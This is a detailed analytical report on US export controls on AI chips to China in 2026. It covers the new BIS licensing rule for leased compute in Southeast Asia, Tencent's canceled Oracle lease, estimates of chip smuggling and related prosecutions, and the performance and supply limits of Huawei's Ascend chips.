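Chips that are already abroad can come under the rule later. If a Malaysian data center bought its chips for local customers and then starts renting large numbers of them to Tencent, it needs a license for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

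The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore cannot rent a Chinese firm 700 H100s at each of ten sites and run them as one cluster. Renting them at ten unlinked sites might be allowed, but that would suit inference better than a large training run. Even then, a provider that shifts users between sites to even out demand is balancing workloads, which could make the sites count as linked.

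Under a separate requirement, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports. Microsoft, for instance, could still bring chips to Malaysia for its own use, but it would need a license to rent chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba.

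BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and a lower standing under US export rules. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

### How much compute the threshold allows

The limit of about 760 H100s allows the same number of H200s, but only about 330 of the more powerful B200s. The table compares the limit with a 10,000-chip cluster and the leases described earlier, assuming that each chip in the two Tencent leases is at least as powerful as a B200. The Chinese technology columnist 大G看科技 (2026) gives the size of the Norwegian cluster in *英伟达叫停东南亚四国发货*.

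| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Norway, 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| 10,000 H100s or H200s | 158 million | 13 |
| Tencent in Indonesia, 6,000 GB300s | At least 216 million | At least 18 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent with Oracle, about 100,000 chips (canceled) | About 3.6 billion | 300 |

A firm could still train a modest model below the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model that takes six or seven weeks on 4,000 H100s would take about eight months on 760. DeepSeek's V3, which needed 2.788 million chip-hours, would take about five months. But both models date from 2024. Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) calls the allowance almost negligible for developers who need clusters of 10,000 chips.

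The threshold also limits inference. Together, 760 H100s have about 61 terabytes of memory. That is enough for about 20 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 8 bits per parameter, with little room left for users' conversations. BIS intended to limit inference, since it describes its target as computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models.

### Tencent's canceled lease with Oracle

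Tencent lost its largest overseas lease before the rule came out. On November 4, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the deal after US officials raised concerns (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*). The five-year lease covered about 100,000 chips and had an estimated value of $7 billion, with about 30 percent, or $2.1 billion, due upfront. Oracle canceled it about five weeks after the companies signed, according to 大G看科技.

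Tencent was also under pressure at home. Senior officials from Guangdong, its home province, visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips. But Oracle was the one that canceled, so the American pressure was probably decisive. According to TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026), Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and neither company responded to its questions.

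The reported price works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour, which looks low given that 大G看科技 puts the rent for the older H100 at $2.35 in March 2026 on a one-year lease. Tencent may have won a large discount because of its size and upfront payment, or the $7 billion may leave out part of the cost.

The cancellation removed about 230,000 of the 330,000 H100-equivalents in the four largest leases with published chip counts. It also showed that the US government could stop a lease without a new rule, at least when the lessor was a large American company with other business to protect.

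The Financial Times reported on November 3 that Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their capacity. This limit could outlast any dispute over the rule. Even with a US license, a cloud company that depends on one Chinese customer might have to find other customers before Nvidia would sell it more chips.

### The stop on server shipments

The rule affected new equipment almost immediately. According to 大G看科技, one server maker stopped all deliveries on November 20, and Nikkei Asia reported the next day that at least two had paused them. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits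 Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

The complete stop goes further than the rule, which allows licensed shipments to these countries and gives some goods already on their way 30 days to arrive. It also delays buyers who have no Chinese tenants. It may be temporary, since Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Nvidia also had reason to be cautious because its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, less than two weeks after he resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

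The stop threatens the growth of Chinese firms' compute abroad more than the compute they already have. IFP estimated in October that three-quarters of the computing power Chinese firms could use abroad was in Southeast Asia, which would be about 790,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese firms did not lose access to those chips on November 19, but most of the growth IFP had forecast for 2027 depended on servers that had not yet arrived.

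### Stalled loans

Banks reacted as quickly as the server makers. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reports that lending to data centers in Southeast Asia had grown from almost nothing to $49 billion in about two years, and that banks including Citi and Standard Chartered had begun reviewing their loans by November 26.

| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Lenders postponed their checks on the deal |
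| Aolani | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

These loans total about $7.8 billion, or 16 percent of the $49 billion. None had definitely collapsed, and people in the industry expected construction to slow, not stop. Still, some banks had trouble selling part of their existing loans. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, suspended its plan to list shares in the United States.

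The lenders' caution makes sense. Under the rule, a Chinese tenant's promise to pay rent is worth much less unless the landlord has a license, and as of late November lenders had no way to judge whether the landlord would get one.

### Slower training at Tencent and Moonshot

Tencent gave the clearest account of how the rule would affect model development. When a Bernstein analyst asked about the rule on the company's November 18 earnings call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called it regrettable and said it set back everyone in China, as the columnist 卫夕指北 (2026) recounts in *小微日活3000万*. He said training would suffer and the next version of the Hunyuan model might take longer to release.

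The company had released a major Hunyuan model about every two months since April, most recently on November 4, so investors had expected the next one around the turn of the year. Lau did not say how long the delay would be. He spoke a day before the rule took effect, so his statement was a forecast. But executives rarely volunteer that their next product will be late, which makes the statement more credible.

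James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, added that the company was leaving some prepaid contracts for computing power. Tencent might recover some of the money in later quarters. The Oracle lease may be one of these contracts.

Tencent must have prepaid about 86 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter, because its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan with prepayments and plus 16.9 billion without them. Most of the prepayments seem to have been for computing power. Tencent went from having 146.9 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of March to having 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash at the end of September.

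Neither executive expected much trouble with inference. Mitchell said Tencent could run it efficiently on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, and he had not yet seen any harm to the cloud business, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

Moonshot has more to lose, because it has neither Tencent's money nor an early stockpile. According to 大G看科技, The Information reported in late July that Moonshot had agreed to pay about $150 million for a cluster of Nvidia B300s in Indonesia. The cluster was to open in 2027 at the earliest, and Moonshot planned to use it for K4, the successor to Kimi K3.

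Moonshot signed this lease before the rule, but the grace period for existing suppliers does not apply because the cluster was not yet running. Aolani's hardware cost about $69,000 per chip, and at that price $150 million would pay for about 2,200 chips, several times the threshold. The landlord would therefore need permission to rent the chips to Moonshot and, unless it is an American company, a license to bring them to Indonesia. As of late November, the lease depended on those approvals, and Moonshot had not publicly abandoned it.

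### How BIS might judge applications

BIS will consider landlords' applications case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to ship chips to its own site abroad. On paper, a landlord therefore has a better chance of approval than its tenant would. But BIS also says the rule should "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Approving a lease of 36,000 B200s would defeat that purpose, while a cluster slightly above the threshold would be easier to justify.

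BIS's recent behavior, however, suggests it may approve licenses readily. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. The agency now has to apply a rule that two other parts of the government wrote. Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule and expected to meet Xi Jinping there, so licenses could also become part of trade negotiations.

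A cloud company executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

### Whether the recommender exemption helps ByteDance

The license requirement for data centers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance has an obvious use for this exemption, because TikTok chooses videos with such a system and serves them from outside China.

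The exemption should therefore cover TikTok's recommendations, but not the training of the language models behind Doubao. But the same chips can do both, so ByteDance could run recommendations on a cluster during the day and train a language model on it at night. The data center renting out the cluster would have to find this out, because the rule requires data centers to investigate their customers.

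If BIS doesn't count recommender work toward the 12 million TPP limit, ByteDance could use its Malaysian cluster without a license only if it kept all but about 330 of the 36,000 B200s on recommendations. That would make the cluster nearly useless for training language models. But if ByteDance currently runs TikTok's recommendations on other chips abroad, it could move that work to the Malaysian cluster and avoid paying for idle machines. Recommender systems are also becoming harder to distinguish from language models, since some newer ones use the same basic design.

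### Leases from before the rule

Cloud companies rented chips to Chinese firms for years on the understanding that this was legal. The new rule casts some doubt on that. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The law firm advises operators to reassess their risk of enforcement.

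A cloud company could defend itself by citing BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. Its position would be weaker if it had bought chips specifically for a Chinese customer and told the exporter something else. The uncertainty also makes applying for a license riskier, because the company would have to describe its Chinese business to the agency that could penalize it.

### What happens on February 17

Existing suppliers must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Nvidia has said its H200 licenses took more than half a year, so many suppliers could still be waiting for an answer on that date unless BIS works much faster or extends the deadline. The comment period ends four weeks before the deadline, which leaves some time for changes.

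A computing provider without a license could reduce its Chinese customers' share to below the threshold and look for other customers. If it carried on as before, it would "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS, which cannot remotely switch off the chips a provider already has, would punish the provider mainly by blocking new ones.

How well that threat works depends on the landlord. Oracle needs a constant supply of Nvidia chips for its other business and would have little reason to risk it for one tenant. A small company with a single Chinese tenant and a large loan might lose more by obeying than by defying BIS. If Aolani had borrowed the full $2.5 billion for its chips, as in the earlier example, it would still owe most of that in February. But defiance would carry other risks. Lenders could refuse to refinance the company, manufacturers could refuse repairs,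 and the Malaysian government would have to consider its own standing with Washington.

### The argument over the rule

Supporters see the rule as closing an obvious gap. Tang and Tran had described renting through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for firms that could not buy the chips. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. ByteDance's lease of 36,000 B200s supports their view.

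The rule does not make Lawler's bill redundant. BIS can control chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, but the rule does not obviously cover a Chinese firm that rents chips in Texas. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. A statute would also be harder than a rule for a later administration to undo.

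Critics worry about the cost to American companies. Before the rule came out, the American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* argued that restricting remote access would probably also limit AI development in the United States. So far the evidence for this is thin. The rule exempts American companies from the five-country licenses, and while chips remain scarce, other customers can rent the ones Tencent cannot. Oracle did lose a large contract while it was borrowing heavily to expand. Southeast Asian companies, including some that may never have had a Chinese customer, have borne heavier costs.

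A harder objection is that the rule will help Huawei. Lau told analysts he expected all Chinese AI companies to rely on domestic chips eventually, as the officials from Guangdong also wanted, but there are too few of these chips in the short run. 大G看科技 cites an estimate that replacing the restricted compute in Southeast Asia would take 500,000 to 620,000 high-end Chinese chips, close to a full year's deliveries. Before the rule, Huawei could already sell everything it made, so new orders from Tencent or ByteDance will add to China's computing power only as fast as chip production can expand.

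## Chips that reach China without a license

Some traders send controlled Nvidia chips to China without a US license. This is a crime in the United States, but selling the chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. Chinese sellers can therefore advertise openly, and their listings are one of the few ways to estimate the size of the trade.

### How many chips

Smuggling seems to have become a large business only after BIS banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early think tank study, found that smuggling occurred only "to a limited extent". Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources had told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

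Later estimates of chip smuggling build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers used known cases to estimate the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation to account for the uncertainty in both. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

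ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and in April 2026 Epoch AI published its own estimates for both years. The table shows the median and 90 percent range of each estimate, taken from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
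| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher mainly when measured in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s.

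Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to account for false accusations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips are detected, with a median of 25 percent.

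The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on that assumption, as a simplified calculation shows. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000. If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and the accounts are 80 percent accurate, the known cases come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total is then about 610,000 if the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, 190,000 if they are 80 percent, and 1.5 million if they are 10 percent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

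The other method estimates the number of sellers in China and how many chips each sold. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024, and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers averaging 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total in this example to about 146,000. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

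The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. All three also rely on many of the same news stories.

Customs records provide a more independent check on estimates of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates.

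If the median of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be three times the compute of all the H20s China had legally imported, which Epoch AI puts at 220,000 H100-equivalents. None of the three estimates covers 2026.

### Megaspeed and the Entity List

Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had found only about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

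The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, Tang of the Associated Press reported. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company with Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 because of his ties to Alice Huang, but those ties are not evidence that chips went to China.

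Singapore decided not to prosecute Alice Huang but barred her from entering the country, according to Caixin's *美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

BIS had added Megaspeed to the Entity List the day before, with its parent company, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not say that any diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Since Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, the listing mainly affects purchases from other suppliers. Megaspeed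 says no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its business. It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

Apex belongs to Alibaba. Corporate records show that one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations under a contract, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). The pledge would make sense if Alibaba had helped pay for servers it planned to rent in Malaysia. Renting them there was generally lawful at the time, and the pledge does not show that any servers went to China. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips, and promised to contest the decision.

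### The Supermicro case and other prosecutions

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a California company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an unnamed Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, just after the US government halted H20 sales.

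Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro says it is not a defendant, and it has cut ties with all three men. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges.

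On December 8, prosecutors connected the case to Megaspeed. A new indictment charges Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, with helping to finance servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026). The Justice Department alleges that he was working on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

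Epoch AI counted the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases separately because it believed that Megaspeed was not the unnamed company in the Supermicro indictment and that the two companies had different suppliers. If Megaspeed's missing chips were part of the Supermicro shipments, the total from known allegations would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. The simplified total would fall from 610,000 to around 430,000, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

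| Case | Alleged size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun, Supermicro contractor | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million sent to China | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Wally Liaw, Supermicro co-founder | Same | Pleaded not guilty. Trial due in March 2027 |
| Steven Chang, Supermicro manager | Same | A fugitive when charged in March 2026 |
| Shuwei Shao | More than $2.5 billion of servers | Charged in the December 2026 indictment |
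| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Three people accused of sending servers to China through Thailand | Unknown | Charged in March 2026 |
| Three people in Singapore | $390 million of servers | Charged with fraud in February 2025 |

*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives Liaw's trial date, and the Justice Department is the source for the Thailand case. The guilty pleas prove that smuggling happened, but not that it reached the much larger totals in the estimates. Prosecutions may reveal only a small part of the trade. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

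### Whether AI firms use smuggled chips

No known court finding identifies a major Chinese AI developer as the user of smuggled chips. The March indictment refers only to customers in China. C4ADS did identify some smaller buyers from Chinese government records. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 controlled Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry.

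Official allegations go somewhat further, but those made on the record against large AI companies do not show smuggling either. The listing of Apex is based on a risk of diversion, and the White House's accusation against Moonshot concerned chips in Thailand, not inside China.

The most specific claims about an AI developer concern DeepSeek and come from anonymous sources. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the idea "farfetched", but promised to pursue any tip. Two months later, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek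 had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government got this information.

An unnamed official's statement is weaker evidence than an indictment, because nobody has to prove it in court. The Information and Reuters made similar claims within a few months, and the large supply of B200s in China makes them plausible, but they remain unproven. DeepSeek's decision to optimize V4 for Huawei's chips does not rule out the claims, since a firm can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

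Nvidia also denies tolerating the trade. Jensen Huang defended its compliance practices before Congress in early December, days before prosecutors charged Shao. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, found Chinese traders advertising servers with Supermicro, Dell and Asus logos. All three companies said they complied strictly with export laws, and the newspaper did not suggest that they knew about the sales.

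### Which buyers smuggled chips suit

Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones, but not prohibitively so. Epoch AI finds that they can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. CNAS cites an order in which a Chinese customer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, $50,000 would rent an H100 for about two and a half years. Buying could therefore make sense for a company that wants to keep its data in China or cannot find anyone to rent it chips.

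Repairs are a bigger problem for large buyers. Nvidia says it provides service and support only for authorized products, so owners of smuggled chips have to rely on independent repairers and spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, the owner of 16 chips would have one or two such faults a year, while the owner of 10,000 would have two or three a day.

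Large training clusters are also hard to assemble from small purchases. Vendors told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, although one vendor described an order for 2,000. Orders of this size suit inference and smaller users, such as a university, a start-up or a company running models for its own staff.

The Supermicro case shows that smugglers may be able to supply far larger clusters. At the average price in Epoch AI's data, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks would have held about 16,000 chips. If one company received all the servers, it would have gained more computing power than either ByteDance or Tencent got from its first H200 deliveries. Prosecutors have not said how many customers received the servers.

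ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had good reasons to avoid buying smuggled chips, at least until November 2026. They could lawfully rent newer chips abroad from owners who handled repairs, and buying smuggled ones could have put them on the Entity List, endangering their licenses and leases. Military institutes and companies already on the list have less to lose and cannot expect a license. The November rule makes lawful renting harder, but its license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries could also leave fewer chips to smuggle.

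## Huawei and other Chinese chips: what can be bought

A Chinese firm can buy Chinese chips without a US license, and Washington cannot cut off its access to them later. By late 2026 demand was so strong that the makers were raising prices. Huawei, the largest supplier, had three main AI chips to offer:

- The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, combines two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in one package.
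- The Ascend 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, is meant for prefill, the processing of a user's prompt.
- The Ascend 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, is meant for training and for decode, the stage that generates the answer. It has the same processor dies as the 950PR but much faster memory.

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sells the 590 and is preparing a stronger chip tentatively called the 690. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are smaller suppliers.

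### Performance, memory and price

The table shows announced peak performance, not speeds measured in use. The Huawei specifications come from Epoch AI. The Cambricon 690 specifications come from the broker Guohai Securities, as cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. The Huawei prices come from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

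| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | Over $16,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 | Over $12,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 | Over $37,000 |
| Cambricon 690 | Over 11,200 | Over 0.71 | 196 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | About $12,000 (2024) |
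| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | About $65,000 (one purchase, October 2026) |

In use, the 910C falls further behind Nvidia. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers concluded it performs 60 percent as well as an H100. By that measure, 10,000 910Cs would do the work of 6,000 H100s, not the 7,600 that the announced figures imply.

The newer chips have less of a track record. The first cluster built on the 950DT started work only in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 are the smaller version, with 96 gigabytes of memory, which Huawei lists at the same bandwidth as the larger one. Guohai Securities says that Cambricon has been mass-producing the 690 since early 2026, but Reuters reported in September that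 the company had not formally launched it.

Prices rose quickly during 2026. The 910C went from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000 in September, and the 950PR from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Reuters' sources said Cambricon had raised the price of the 690 by 20 to 30 percent. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had published no such news and that investors should rely on its official filings.

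At these prices, the 950DT costs about $74,000 per H100-equivalent, more than the H200 even at China's inflated prices. It is better value for memory bandwidth, at about $9,300 per terabyte per second compared with $13,500 for the H200. The 910C is cheaper than the 950DT on both measures, but it has slower links and cannot natively compute in the 8-bit format that many newer models use. Epoch AI calculated that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar, but it assumed a price of $20,000. At the price Reuters reports, the 950DT provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

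### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack.

The totals below are the specifications of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025.

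| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 289 | 180 | 1.6 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip, each way (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 900 | 0.4 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

CloudMatrix is the more powerful system, but it uses about 2.4 times as much electricity per operation. Its 910C chips alone would cost more than $6 million at September 2026 prices.

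The large system is most useful for running models made up of many experts, such as DeepSeek's V3. With 384 chips, a provider could put each of V3's 256 experts on its own chip, whereas each chip in Nvidia's rack would have to hold three or four. A chip with only one expert reads fewer parameters from memory for each token and has more memory left for users' conversations. The chips have to exchange many messages, but the messages are tiny, so Huawei's slower links matter less than they would for large transfers.

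Nvidia's advantage in link speed also holds only within a rack. Between racks, each chip can send 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth of the speed inside. A job that needs 300 chips working closely together can run entirely on CloudMatrix's fast network, but on Nvidia's system it has to use the slower links between racks. Nvidia's chips are so much stronger, though, that many jobs fit within a single rack.

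The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system, and data moving between groups travels over shared connections that may be congested. Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second in each direction for each chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the whole system works.

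Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" (systems of this kind) based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, together they contain more than 384,000 910Cs.

### What limits output

To make an Ascend chip, a factory first prints processor dies on a silicon wafer. Another plant then packages the working dies with memory. Huawei gets its dies mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing machines because of US and allied export controls.

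SMIC's limits help explain why the 950 has a third less TPP than the older 910C. McGuire says the decline may be a sign that SMIC struggles to make advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan had made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI points to the size of the dies, which Huawei reduced from about 665 square millimeters to about 400. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

The effect can be large. If 70 percent of the 137-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's phones work, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, then at the same defect rate about 18 percent of 910C dies and 35 percent of 950 dies would work. More of the smaller 950 dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer as with the 910C. Although each 950 is weaker, a wafer of them would provide about twice the computing power.

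Huawei also had a large stock of foreign dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in violation of export controls. The report forecast that this stock would run out by mid-2026, but that SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 in 2026. At the yield in the example above, a third of the 2026 capacity could supply dies for about 6 million Ascend 950s a year, far more than Huawei is making.

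High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Before and shortly after BIS restricted the sale of foreign HBM, Chinese companies obtained about 13 million stacks of it, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between BIS announcing the controls in December 2024 and enforcing them.

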